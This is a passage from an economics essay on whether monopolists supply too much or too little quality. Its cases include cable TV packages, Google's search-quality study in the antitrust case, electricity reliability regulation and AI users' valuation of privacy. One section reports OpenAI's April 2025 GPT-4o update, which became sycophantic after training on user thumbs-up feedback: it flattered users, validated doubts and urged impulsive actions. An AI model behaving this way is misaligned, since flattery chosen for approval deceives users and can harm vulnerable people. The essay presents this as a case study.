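The published abstract by Crawford and colleagues understates their result. It describes qualities as 23% to 55% higher than the social optimum and prices as 33% to 74% higher, but the detailed results show that these percentages are cuts from the actual levels. On average, the planner would lower quality by 23% for small packages and 55% for the largest, and would lower prices by 33% and 74%. A 55% cut means that actual quality is more than twice the optimum, and a 74% cut means that the actual price is nearly four times the optimum.

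With the planner's packages and prices, consumer surplus would rise by an average of 116%. Much of this gain would be profit passed on to subscribers, and total surplus would rise by 17%. A real company would lose money at the planner's prices because they cover only the cost of serving each subscriber, not fixed costs such as laying the cable, which the model leaves out.

If the planner has to keep the actual prices, the best quality is instead higher than the actual level, by 55% for small packages and 7% for the others. This would happen in any market, whatever the viewers' tastes, because a company that has chosen its most profitable quality loses almost no profit by improving the package slightly at the same price, while every subscriber gains. More channels are the only way to give subscribers more for their money when the price is stuck at a high level, but if the price can fall to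 cost, many viewers are better off with fewer channels and a smaller bill.

The results also varied with the number of packages a system offered. Quality was too high in about 85% of the observations with two packages and 95% of those with three, but in only about 20% of those with one. Single-package systems, the case closest to Spence's, made up more than half of the sample, and their quality was usually too low.

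### Why a better rival changes the answer

Crawford and colleagues attribute the excess quality to satellite television. Satellite packages had more and better channels on average than cable packages at every level, so a cable company could lose its keenest viewers to satellite, as well as those who might make do with an aerial. They cite a theoretical result from Champsaur and Rochet's *Multiproduct Duopolists* (1989) that a seller facing a high-quality alternative may make its own products too good. In the same theory, firms have a reason to keep their products different from a rival's, so not every company should be expected to raise quality.

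In Chu's (2008) working paper, *The Effect of Satellite Entry on Product Quality for Cable Television*, the marginal buyers are people deciding between cable and satellite, who care more about quality than the typical cable subscriber does. When a company improves its packages to keep them, it gives the typical subscriber more quality than that person wants to pay for. Weyl and White ask whether people choosing between rivals resemble the average buyer. Here they value quality more, so competition pushes quality up and can push it past the optimum.

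Satellite companies set the same prices and packages nationwide, so a local cable company could improve its offer without provoking a response. Cable systems with several packages also had lower estimated costs of providing high quality, which may be why they were more likely to compete with satellite.

The raw data fit this account. Cable packages were better in markets where satellite companies also carried local channels, which made satellite a closer substitute. The largest of three packages had an average quality of 10.85 in those markets and 9.53 elsewhere. But satellite companies may have added local channels first in growing markets, where cable companies had other reasons to improve their packages.

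Crawford and colleagues therefore simulate the same markets without satellite. In Evansville, Illinois, which they chose as a typical two-package market, the cable company's larger package is about 80% higher in quality than the one the planner would choose when satellite is present. Without satellite, the company and the planner choose the same quality for that package. Across the whole sample, removing satellite makes quality too low in most markets, whether the company sells one, two or three packages.

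Crawford and colleagues also simulate the market in Austin, Texas, one of the minority of single-package markets where quality was too high, to test Spence's cross-derivative rule. They make the cross-derivative positive or negative by varying the assumed link between viewers' sensitivity to price and their taste for quality. Without satellite, quality is too high when the cross-derivative is positive and too low when it is negative, as the rule predicts. With satellite, quality is often too high even when the cross-derivative is negative. This does not necessarily contradict Spence, because his test applies to the same-quantity benchmark and they compare quality with the full optimum.

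The benchmark may also explain some of the excess. The planner serves even people priced out of cable, who might prefer a cheaper, plainer package, as the headphone maker's excluded buyers did. The estimates do not separate this effect from the influence of viewers who might switch to satellite.

Gomes, Lozachmeur and Maestri (2019), in *Nonlinear Pricing in Oligopoly*, offer another explanation. Crawford and colleagues estimate that viewers who care most about quality are also the most sensitive to price. Because these viewers readily switch companies, companies earn only a thin margin on their premium packages and make more from less keen, more loyal viewers. A company can keep the loyal viewers from choosing the premium package by adding more channels than they would pay for. This makes the large package too good, the reverse of Mussa and Rosen's result that the small package is too poor.

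Both explanations require a rival, but only the one from Gomes and colleagues requires keen viewers to be the most willing to switch. In the Evansville simulation, quality is still too high when Crawford and colleagues assume that keen viewers are the least sensitive to price. This favours the satellite explanation for Evansville, although the tendency that Gomes and colleagues describe could still add to excess quality elsewhere.

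### How far to trust the estimates

Crawford and colleagues derived the results without satellite from a model fitted to years when satellite was already available. Some of the planner's packages are also unlike anything on sale. The smallest of three has about a third of the quality of the actual one, so its estimated value depends on the assumed taste and cost curves far from the packages those systems sold. The size of the excess in quality is therefore less certain than its direction. The planner also counts the cable company's profit but not the satellite companies', although improved cable packages take some of their customers. Including that loss would probably increase the estimated excess.

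A single measure of quality also hides differences in what people watch. A sports fan and a parent of small children may each want only half of a large package, but different halves. The planner could cut both halves but could not give each household only the half it wants. Weighting all channels equally gives similar estimates of taste but does not solve this problem. The problem would be worse for AI models, because better privacy and fewer wrong answers may appeal to different users.

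The market for television channels is also simpler than the market for safety features. Viewers can see the line-up before they subscribe, and an extra sports channel benefits only subscribers, while a safety feature can also protect other people. Even a perfect estimate of this kind for an AI model would measure only what safety is worth to the people who pay for it.

Crawford and colleagues have to assume that cable companies chose the most profitable quality, and Chu's work provides a partly independent check on that assumption. Chu uses data that include 1992 and 1993, before satellite arrived, and assumes that companies chose the most profitable prices but doesn't assume that they chose the most profitable quality. Chu finds that actual packages were generally similar to the most profitable ones, which supports the assumption Crawford and colleagues make.

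In the 2008 working paper, Chu compares actual packages with a simulation in which satellite never arrives. Satellite led cable companies to raise both the quality and the price of their best package in 60% of cases. They raised quality and cut the price in 23% of cases, and lowered both in 17%. Consumer surplus would have been 4.3% higher if companies had been able to change only their prices in response.

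The published version, *The effect of satellite entry on cable television prices and product quality* (Chu, 2010), reverses two of these findings. It finds that cable companies typically respond to satellite entry by raising quality and lowering prices, and that consumers as a whole would be worse off without competition over quality, because companies would also compete less on price.

This is compatible with Crawford and colleagues' finding that quality was too high. Their planner lowers quality and brings prices down to cost, while Chu removes only the competition over quality and leaves companies free to set prices. Subscribers as a group can gain from that competition even if a cheaper, lower-quality package would benefit them more. In both versions of Chu's study, viewers with the weakest taste for quality would have been better off without this competition.

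## Experiments that companies run on their own users

Economists who study cable television cannot change the packages, so they infer buyers' valuations from prices and subscriber numbers. A company with a digital product can test a change directly. It gives one random group of users a different version, keeps a second group on the usual one, and compares how many people in each group stop using the product. Large technology companies run these A/B tests constantly. Google had 16,871 experiments running on live traffic in 2023, according to its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025). When a test lowers quality, the extra departures show how marginal users respond, because inframarginal users stay.

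### Two departures out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people each pay $10 a month for an app, and serving one more person costs nothing. The company switches them to a version that costs it $50 a month less to run. All 100 dislike the new version, and two cancel. The company loses $20 a month in revenue but saves $50, so it makes the change permanent.

The company has learned that none of the other 98 users lost enough to leave. Each might have paid $3 a month to keep the better version, or only 10 cents. The table shows the monthly effect in both cases, assuming the app had been worth $10.25 to each of the two people who left.

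| | If the 98 lose $3 each | If the 98 lose 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Company's saving | +$50 | +$50 |
| Lost subscriptions | −$20 | −$20 |
| Loss to the two who left | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Loss to the 98 who stayed | −$294 | −$9.80 |
| Change in total surplus | −$264.50 | +$19.70 |

The cheaper version is a bad idea in the first case and a good one in the second, but the company sees two cancellations and an extra $30 of profit in both.

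The company could work out the marginal buyer's valuation with a second experiment. Suppose it keeps the better version for another 100 subscribers but raises their price by $1, and four of them leave. The quality cut drove away half as many people, so the marginal buyer valued the lost quality at about 50 cents. In the earlier notation, a small change in quality at a fixed price changes the number of buyers at the rate P_q/(−P_x). Here 1/(−P_x) is four, the number of buyers lost per dollar of price increase, and multiplying it by 50 cents gives the two departures after the quality cut.

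A company cannot tell from the number of departures alone whether many users were close to leaving and cared slightly about the change, or few were close to leaving and cared a lot. If its product is free, it does not need to know which, because its revenue depends on how many people use the product.

Real tests need far more than 100 people, because some users cancel every month whatever the company does. If 2% normally cancel, the company needs roughly 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Only a company with many users can measure small effects on retention (the share of users who stay).

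In the test behind its news report, Google set out to remove all results from European press publishers from Search, Discover and Google News for 1% of users in several European countries. Such a test can measure what news is worth to Google rather than to readers. If a reader misses the news results but keeps using Google, Google loses little or nothing even though the reader is worse off.

### What worse search results would cost Google

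The best-known evidence of this kind comes from *United States v. Google*, in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. His opinion drew on a 2020 Google study of how lower search quality would affect its business. He found that Google could make its search product significantly worse without losing search revenue, and he treated this as a sign of monopoly power.

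The study was supporting evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) explains that the finding of monopoly power in search rested on Google's 89.2% market share and on barriers to entry, such as high capital costs and Google's control of the main ways people reach a search engine.

On appeal, the Department of Justice uses the study to defend the court's definition of the market. Google argues that the market should include specialised sites such as Amazon and Yelp. A common legal test of a proposed market is whether a single firm controlling all its products could profitably raise the price. Search is free to users, so a fall in quality can replace a rise in price. If Google could worsen its results and keep its revenue, specialised sites were not taking enough users away to restrain it. This test depends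 entirely on marginal users, because the change is unprofitable only if enough users would leave.

Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who has worked on search rankings for more than 18 years and says he set up the experiments, thinks the judge misread them. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2025), he says people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better. He says the judge mistook big numbers for small ones, and apparently treated 1% as "basically zero".

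Whether 1% is small depends on the comparison. Google earned $146 billion from advertising worldwide in 2021, according to its appeal brief. If the 1% referred to revenue, it would be worth almost $1.5 billion a year, enough to pay for a lot of engineering. It could still be small compared with the drop in quality that caused it. Google tracks quality with its IS score, which is based on people's ratings of search results, and sometimes compares changes in the score to the effect of removing Wikipedia. Moulton knows of no experiment that removed Wikipedia. He complains that the government took two impressive numbers and divided the effect on users by the change in quality to argue that quality hardly matters.

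He also thinks this ratio understates the effect because both numbers are noisy. If a company compares many ranking changes and half the variation in their measured quality is random error, a simple estimate of how much quality affects use would be about half its true size. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ratio, though correcting for the noise would not by itself turn a negligible effect into a large one.

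Moulton and the judge may also be describing different outcomes. Moulton measured use and says he never learned the effect on advertising revenue, because Google keeps its search and advertising teams apart. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports, citing Google's brief, that only about 20% of Google queries have commercial intent. If worse results mainly discouraged people from looking up history or first aid, use could fall noticeably while revenue barely moved. However, the Justice Department's brief cites Google's chief economist, who explained that the company answers questions about ancient history so that people will also use it to look for frying pans. A short experiment could end before that benefit appears in revenue.

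Use can rise at first when quality falls. Someone who needs three searches to find what one used to find will look like a more enthusiastic user until they give up. Moulton recommends research showing that short-term and long-term measures of use can move in opposite directions, and says that Google tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative.

Google's own evidence in the case includes another set of retention tests. In 2014, Mozilla switched the default search engine in its Firefox browser from Google to Yahoo. According to PPC Land's account of Google's brief, searches fell as users left the default, and Yahoo responded by showing more ads to those who remained. Mozilla later returned to Google and has periodically tested other defaults since. Each time, a substantial number of users went back to Google within days. Google presents this as proof that people choose it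 for its quality.

These tests are compatible with the 2020 study. Moving someone to another search engine is a bigger change than making Google somewhat worse, and it leaves them with a product they want to switch away from. If Google is much better than Bing for a particular user, it can lose a good part of its lead before that user has any reason to switch. So the further a product is ahead of its rivals, the more quality its committed users can lose without the loss showing up in a count of departures. Habit and default settings have the same effect, and the court found that defaults were an important part of Google's power.

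The 2020 study therefore supports the claim that Google has few marginal users, at least when measured by revenue. It does not show that Google made its results worse, or how much users would lose if it did. Google said in a court filing, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*, that it sets yearly targets for raising its IS score. Moulton finds it perverse to use experiments meant to improve the product as evidence that Google has no incentive to improve it. But a company can work hard on quality and still provide less than its users would pay for, as the software monopolist did when it supplied half the optimal quality.

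The case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington. The final judgment, most of which took effect on February 3, 2026, requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with results and advertisements. Google asked the court in May to overturn the ruling. The Justice Department replied on October 21 and also asked for a ban on payments for default placement, which Mehta had refused to order. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides requested oral argument as soon as December 9. According to the Department, Google has not argued that any of the factual findings behind the search monopoly ruling are clearly wrong, so the court may never decide what the quality study meant.

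### The chatbot update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days even though users seemed to like it more than the previous version. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the chatbot also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

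Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

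Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which record ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the user data over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

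The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early use, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its account of the reversal, OpenAI does not mention users leaving.

Later reporting suggests that return visits played a larger role. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for an investigation published in November 2025. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the company overruled concerns about the model from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account, which lists patterns of use among the things its tests measure. The Decoder's summary of the same investigation adds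 that OpenAI still relies on returning users as a key measure of success.

The episode is good evidence that a leading AI developer let users' immediate responses outweigh its experts' doubts, but weaker evidence of a Spence distortion, which requires marginal and average users to value a change differently. Return visits depend on marginal users, who might otherwise have stayed away, while thumbs-up ratings can come from anyone, and committed users have more chances to give them. Both measures were apparently better with the update, so nothing suggests that OpenAI pleased its hesitant users at the expense of its loyal ones.

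What users liked in the moment conflicted with what they would have valued on reflection. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a doubtful business, give its encouraging answer a thumbs-up, and return the next day to plan the launch. If the business fails a year later, they may wish the chatbot had argued with them, but the test will have ended long before then. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

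The same problem affects the theory, which measures benefit by willingness to pay. If people will pay for flattery that harms them, both the marginal and the average valuation are too high, and a seller that set quality perfectly according to the average valuation would still make the product too flattering.

A few users may have been severely harmed. According to The Decoder, the investigation documented 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. The April update cannot explain all of the trouble, since The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, dates one of the first signs to March. That month, OpenAI's leaders began receiving emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had.

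An A/B test is badly suited to finding such cases. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 50 crises amount to one per ten million users. A test on a million people would probably have included none, even if the true number was five times higher. Retention data could also be misleading, because someone who is losing touch with reality and talks to the chatbot all day looks like a very satisfied user.

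After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. If it follows through, experts can overrule the marginal user on some questions. OpenAI would then have to accept any resulting loss of use. The Star has asked whether making the chatbot safer will undermine the company's growth.

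### Testing a safeguard

A developer could answer that question for a particular safeguard by giving it to a random group of users and measuring retention. The test would show how many users the developer loses because of the safeguard while the test runs. It could easily understate what even the marginal user would pay for the safeguard, because people notice a refusal or a warning at once but seldom notice that an accident has been prevented.

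Suppose a developer tests a filter on a million users. Each month the filter prevents a $10,000 loss for one user in 100,000, so it is worth 10 cents a month to each user. It also wrongly refuses some harmless requests, which costs each user 5 cents in annoyance. Everyone is better off with the filter, including users who are nearly indifferent about using the product. But users see only the refusals, and 3,000 of them leave. If each brought in $5 a month, the developer records a loss of $15,000 a month and no gain.

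The bias is smaller when users can tell that a safeguard is helping them, as in Jiménez-Durán's Twitter experiment, where reporting hateful posts made the users those posts targeted more active. A chatbot that makes fewer obvious mistakes might also keep more users. Retention tests will therefore probably favour accuracy on everyday questions over protection against rare disasters, even if users would care more about the disasters once they understood the risk.

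A longer test would count people who leave after a bad experience, but it would still miss some effects. If a safeguard improves the developer's reputation, users with and without it hear the same news, so comparing the two groups misses any customers gained. A longer test would also miss harm to users who stay, which researchers can detect only by measuring something other than use, such as users' well-being. The forum post that quotes OpenAI's first statement also links to a randomised study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of chatbots' psychosocial effects.

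A company can also learn from committed users by offering them a choice. In the app example, it could keep the better version available at $10 and offer the cheaper one at a discount, with different discounts for different random groups. A subscriber who turns down a discount of $2 a month values the better version at over $2 a month more than the cheaper one, however far they are from cancelling. With enough groups, the company could estimate the average valuation as well as the marginal one. It has little reason to pay for this information unless it plans to sell both versions. The choices would also be informative only about features whose benefits users can judge for themselves.

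## Surveys that try to measure the average valuation

A regulator cannot infer the average valuation of quality from market prices, so Spence suggested a form of regulation that might improve quality without that information. Electricity regulators have instead tried to estimate the average valuation by surveying customers, and researchers have begun to ask AI users similar questions.

### A limit on profit

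Spence suggested rate-of-return regulation, which limits a company's profit to a percentage of its capital. The company can then earn more by owning more capital. If better quality requires more capital, such as thicker pipes or spare power lines, the limit gives the company a reason to improve quality.

Suppose a water company pays its investors 6% a year and the regulator lets it earn 8%. New pipes would cost $10 million, or $600,000 a year to finance. Customers as a group value the better supply at $900,000 a year, but the company could collect only $500,000 for it based on the marginal buyer's valuation, so an unregulated monopolist would not lay the pipes. The regulated company has been keeping its prices below the most profitable level to stay within its limit, so it has room to raise them and collect the additional $800,000 a year that the new capital allows. It keeps $200,000 of this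 after paying its investors, so it lays the pipes without anyone having to measure how much customers as a group value them.

But the company would do the same if customers valued the pipes at only $400,000. The limit rewards capital whether or not buyers want what it provides, and it makes matters worse if quality was already too high. Besanko (1988), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, studies a monopolist with a range of products and finds that, under plausible assumptions about technology, the limit raises quality for every buyer, and for some raises it above the social optimum. Buyers still gain overall. Total surplus also rises if the permitted return is close to what the monopolist would have earned without the limit, so a mild limit is safer than a strict one.

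The effect on quality also depends on which goods use more capital. In *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988), the limit raises quality throughout the range if the high-quality goods are more capital-intensive, and lowers it if the low-quality goods are. An AI developer under such a limit would gain from buying more data centres, whether it used them to test its models or to make the models more powerful. It would gain nothing from hiring safety researchers if the regulator counted their salaries as running costs.

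### A limit on price

Regulators more often limit the price, which can make quality worse. When the price cannot rise, the company profits from a better product only by attracting more buyers. A small improvement attracts P_q/(−P_x) more buyers, and each adds the margin between price and marginal cost. At the monopoly price this margin equals −x·P_x, so the improvement earns x·P_q, as it did when the monopolist raised the price instead. A price cap shrinks the margin. If the cap lowers the price to marginal cost, the company gains nothing from another buyer and therefore nothing from improving quality.

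Suppose a regulator caps the price of the headphones from the earlier example at 0.60, down from 0.85. The firm lowers quality from 0.55 to 0.33. Total surplus still rises, from 0.473 to 0.501, because more people can afford headphones. But the best quality at a price of 0.60 would be 0.76, which would bring total surplus to 0.587. A minimum quality standard would therefore help in this market with the price capped, even though it did harm when the firm could respond by raising its price.

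Brennan (2018), in *Inducing Optimal Quality Under Price Caps*, makes the same point about postal services, that a capped firm provides more than the minimum quality but less than the best level at the regulated price. But according to Ovaere (2017), in *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility*, some of the best-known results depend on whether better quality makes people buy more or less. In one model he cites, a price cap lowers the kind of quality that takes investment and raises the kind that takes effort.

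Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1987), in *Monopoly and Quality Distortion*, find an exception in which a price ceiling leads a monopolist that sells several versions to improve the cheapest ones. Suppose a seller has two customers, one who values each unit of quality at $4 and another who values it at $3. A product of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make, so the best qualities for them are 4 and 3. The seller sets the basic version's quality below 3 to stop the $4 customer from trading down.

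| | Basic quality | Premium quality | Premium price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 2 | 4 | $14 | $12.00 |
| Ceiling of $13 | 2.06 | 3.76 | $13 | $12.03 |
| Ceiling of $10 | 2.24 | 3.06 | $10 | $11.76 |

Without a ceiling, the seller must take $1 off the premium price for each unit of quality it adds to the basic version, or the keen customer will switch. With a ceiling of $13, the seller makes the premium version a little worse. When it then adds a unit of quality to the basic version, it can keep the keen customer by restoring a quarter of a unit of premium quality, which is worth $1 to that customer and costs only about 94 cents. Because improving the basic version is now cheaper, the seller improves it more. The premium version gets worse, as in the single-product case, and a ceiling much below $13 does more harm through the premium version than good through the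 basic one. Besanko and colleagues likewise show that total surplus rises if the price regulation is slight enough. Their result fits the pattern among regulated cable systems, where the smaller packages improved most.

In *Inequality-Aware Regulation*, Mäkimattila (2025) finds that a regulator that cares how the gains are shared should require an affordable basic version and leave the company free to price premium ones, in combination with rules that tie prices to costs.

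### Paying for quality directly

Many regulators now add a payment for quality to their limits on price or revenue. Ovaere tracks Norway and the 28 countries that were in the EU in 2016. In 1999, three of these countries gave their local electricity networks incentives for both low cost and good quality. By 2016, 18 did.

In his version of the scheme, the company bears a share b_C of any extra cost, and customers cover the rest through their bills. For each extra unit of quality, the company receives a share b_q of V, which is what the unit is worth to customers. It therefore improves quality until

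b_q · V = b_C · C_q.

If the two shares are equal, they cancel, leaving V = C_q, which is the planner's condition if V includes every customer's valuation. The company no longer needs to consider its marginal buyer's valuation, because the regulator pays it according to the average valuation.

Norway used 0.6 for both shares when Ovaere wrote. In Great Britain, electricity networks bore about half of any extra cost but received the full value of extra quality, so they could profit by spending up to £2 on an improvement worth £1 to customers. Ovaere found the same imbalance in most of his cases, and his model predicts that quality is too high in those cases. An error in V would similarly distort quality, so the regulator's method of estimating V matters a good deal.

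### The price of a power cut

For electricity, V is called the value of lost load, which is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of supply. Hardly any household disconnects from the grid because of an extra power cut, so a network's sales contain almost no information about this value. Regulators rely on surveys, the method Sibly recommended for quality in general.

The Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) draws on answers from 3,600 households and 2,323 businesses. Each household first said whether it would pay, say, A$8 more a month to avoid two unexpected one-hour power cuts a year, both on winter weekdays outside peak hours. Those who said yes then considered A$16, and those who said no considered A$4. Finally, everyone gave the most they would pay. The regulator capped the answers at A$32 a month, roughly the cost of a backup power system that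 would prevent the same cuts.

Households then made eight choices, each among three kinds of power cut. The cuts differed in length, timing and extent, and the worse ones usually came with a discount on the bill. The regulator used these choices to work out how much more it matters to lose power for six hours than for one. It divided the resulting amounts by the electricity customers would have used, and weighted each type of cut by how often it happens.

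The average household would pay about $4.92 a month to avoid the two short power cuts, but 37% would pay nothing. If those households were also the closest to giving up grid electricity, an unregulated monopolist would earn nothing from preventing the cuts, however much the other 63% valued it. The survey was not designed to measure this. Some people who do mind power cuts may have answered zero because they think they already pay enough.

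The values per kilowatt-hour vary widely between customers, and between one survey and the next.

| Customers | 2019 survey, in 2024 prices | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $29.02 | $41.48 |
| Farms | $45.65 | $22.25 |
| Commercial businesses | $53.66 | $34.39 |
| Industrial businesses | $76.89 | $33.49 |
| Very large industrial sites | $142.22 | $12.22 |
| Very large metals sites | $23.94 | $5.38 |

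The largest industrial sites are unlikely to have come to mind power cuts 90% less in five years. The Australian Energy Regulator notes that the mix of sites was very different in 2024, and it had only 37 usable responses from all very large businesses. The household figure is more reliable but also needs careful interpretation. It rose by 43% after inflation, while willingness to pay to avoid the two short power cuts rose by only 16%. Part of the remaining increase came from lower estimates of how much electricity households lose in a power cut, which the regulator took from a new data source.

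NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* has the same problem with units. Its headline value per megawatt-hour is close to one from 2011, but only because a fall in the compensation customers want for a short power cut was offset by a fall in their electricity use. British customers care more about avoiding power cuts in winter than in summer, yet the value per megawatt-hour is lower in winter because they use more power then. NERA therefore questions whether anyone should keep reporting the value per megawatt-hour.

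The wording of the question can matter even more. People usually want far more money to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. Electricity North West's *VoLL summary factsheet* lists values of £2,000 and £17,500 per megawatt-hour for willingness to pay, and £17,500 and £47,500 for willingness to accept. Spence's theory uses willingness to pay. The Australian study uses both measures, since households said what they would pay to avoid short power cuts and then chose discounts for putting up with longer ones.

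PIAC's *Submission to AER Values of Customer Reliability Methodology Draft Determination* (2024) goes further, calling the Australian method unfit for purpose. PIAC, an advocacy organisation, argues that a very short survey cannot reveal how people would trade reliability against cost, and that even energy professionals would be unable to answer the questions. This criticism seems stronger for the choices among 12-hour and six-hour power cuts in different seasons than for the opening question, which most people could answer from experience.

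### From a survey to a standard

Regulators use these figures despite their faults. A network planner can multiply the value of lost load by the amount of lost supply that a new line would prevent, and build the line if the result exceeds its cost. The Australian regulator advises planners to use values for the customers who would benefit, so they would use a different value for a line to a smelter than for a line to a suburb.

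A standard for the whole power system is set by comparing the same value with the cost of spare capacity. Suppose a reserve power station costs £72,000 a year for each megawatt, and customers value lost load at £24,000 per megawatt-hour. Three hours of lost load would cost customers £72,000 for each megawatt, so the station is worth having if the system would otherwise run short for more than three hours a year. According to Ecorys' *The value of lost load for electricity in the Netherlands* (2022), EU rules require a country to set a standard from these two quantities before it can pay power stations to stay available.

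Great Britain has a reliability standard of three hours a year. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews the system operator's recommendations, observes that ministers and the operator have preferred more security than that since 2014. They may think the surveys understate what people would pay, or they may fear the blame for a blackout more than the cost of preventing one.

A regulator can also use the value to set a penalty. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, adopted £24,040 per megawatt-hour in its *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026). The figure applies to the scheme that rewards or penalises local networks for interruptions, in the price controls that begin in April 2028. At that value, a fault that cuts off 10,000 homes for an hour, when each would have used half a kilowatt-hour, counts as a loss of about £120,000.

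The study behind the decision also offered values that vary by circumstance, but Ofgem preferred a single figure because it is clearer and consistent with its other price controls. Ofgem accepts that the customers who suffer most can be overlooked when values are averaged, and keeps a separate fund for people with at least 12 high-voltage interruptions in three years. An average valuation leads to the quality that maximises total surplus, but customers who lose power every few months may not think that quality is good enough.

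### What AI users say they would pay

Power cuts are convenient to value because everyone knows what they are like and the network can count them. Most people have not experienced the failures that AI safety work is meant to prevent, and a regulator might struggle to measure any improvement in safety. Laffont and Maskin (1987), in *Monopoly with Asymmetric Information about Quality*, consider a regulator that cannot see quality any better than buyers can. It can tax or subsidise sales but, unlike the electricity schemes, cannot pay for quality directly.

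Privacy is easier to describe, and the best recent figures concern it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, recruited through an online panel in June 2026 and weighted to match the country's AI users. Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company could review conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

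Zou converts the choices into money by comparing the effect of each feature with the effect of the price. A promise of no human review made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar in price made them about one point less likely, so the promise is worth roughly $11 a month.

| Promise | All choices | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
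| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The order of the three is more believable than the amounts. The amounts add up to more than $20 a month, but only 32% of the ChatGPT users surveyed had any paid plan, and a quarter had bought one for themselves. More than 80% of all respondents were worried about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou attributes this gap mainly to ignorance, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed, and those who did know took more steps to protect themselves. People also tend to state higher amounts when they don't actually have to pay.

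An experiment can use real money. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants choose whether to use a personalised AI shopping assistant that may leak their data, and a leak lowers their expected earnings in a later round of bargaining. They then state what they would pay for a label that guarantees no leak. This tests whether people understand a privacy risk well enough to put a price on it, but the price depends on the sums at stake in the game, so it could not serve as V for a real assistant.

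These studies estimate how much privacy is worth, in money, to individual users. A business might pay much more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, as the law firm in an earlier example would, but measuring that would require a survey of businesses.

### Do hesitant users care more or less?

A regulator that set quality itself would need only the average valuation, but the direction of the Spence distortion also depends on the valuations of users who are close to leaving. Neither Zou's study nor *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* compares these users' valuations with those of committed users, and the available clues conflict.

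Zou's figures for sensitive tasks suggest that committed users care more about privacy. If people who depend on an assistant also trust it with their medical and financial affairs, they have more to lose from a leak than someone who asks it for film recommendations. People who used more platforms had also adopted more privacy tools, though they had more opportunities to discover them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents said what they would pay for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for them. Worries about privacy did not predict whether they would pay at all, but among those willing to make a one-off payment, the more worried offered more. For monthly payments, the link was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If the people who offer most are the inframarginal buyers, a monopolist would provide too little privacy.

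Other survey answers suggest the opposite. Zou asked people why they did not use AI for certain tasks. For personal advice, the most common reason was concern about their data, and for companionship it was distrust. People who are undecided about these uses may value privacy more than those who already confide in a chatbot, so a developer that wanted their business would have a strong reason to protect privacy. For coding, work and factual questions, the main obstacle was cost, which suggests that the undecided care more about the price. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay a monthly fee. Distrust therefore seems to keep some buyers away, but it is unclear whether any safety feature a developer could offer would win them over.

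The sign of the distortion may therefore differ between uses of the same product, as it did between the acoustics and the introductory talk at the concert hall. A developer that charges one price for everything responds to a mix of these users that depends on how many of each kind are close to leaving.

Zou's experiment came close to measuring this. The marginal buyers are the respondents who accepted a plan at one price but rejected both plans when prices were a few dollars higher, and there must have been some. But Zou left the rejections out of the estimates to describe people who would choose some plan. The survey also excluded people who do not use AI, some of whom might start if they trusted it. With the rejections and the nonusers included, the same questions could show whether the marginal buyer would pay more or less than $11.20 to keep human reviewers out.

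### Worry without a price

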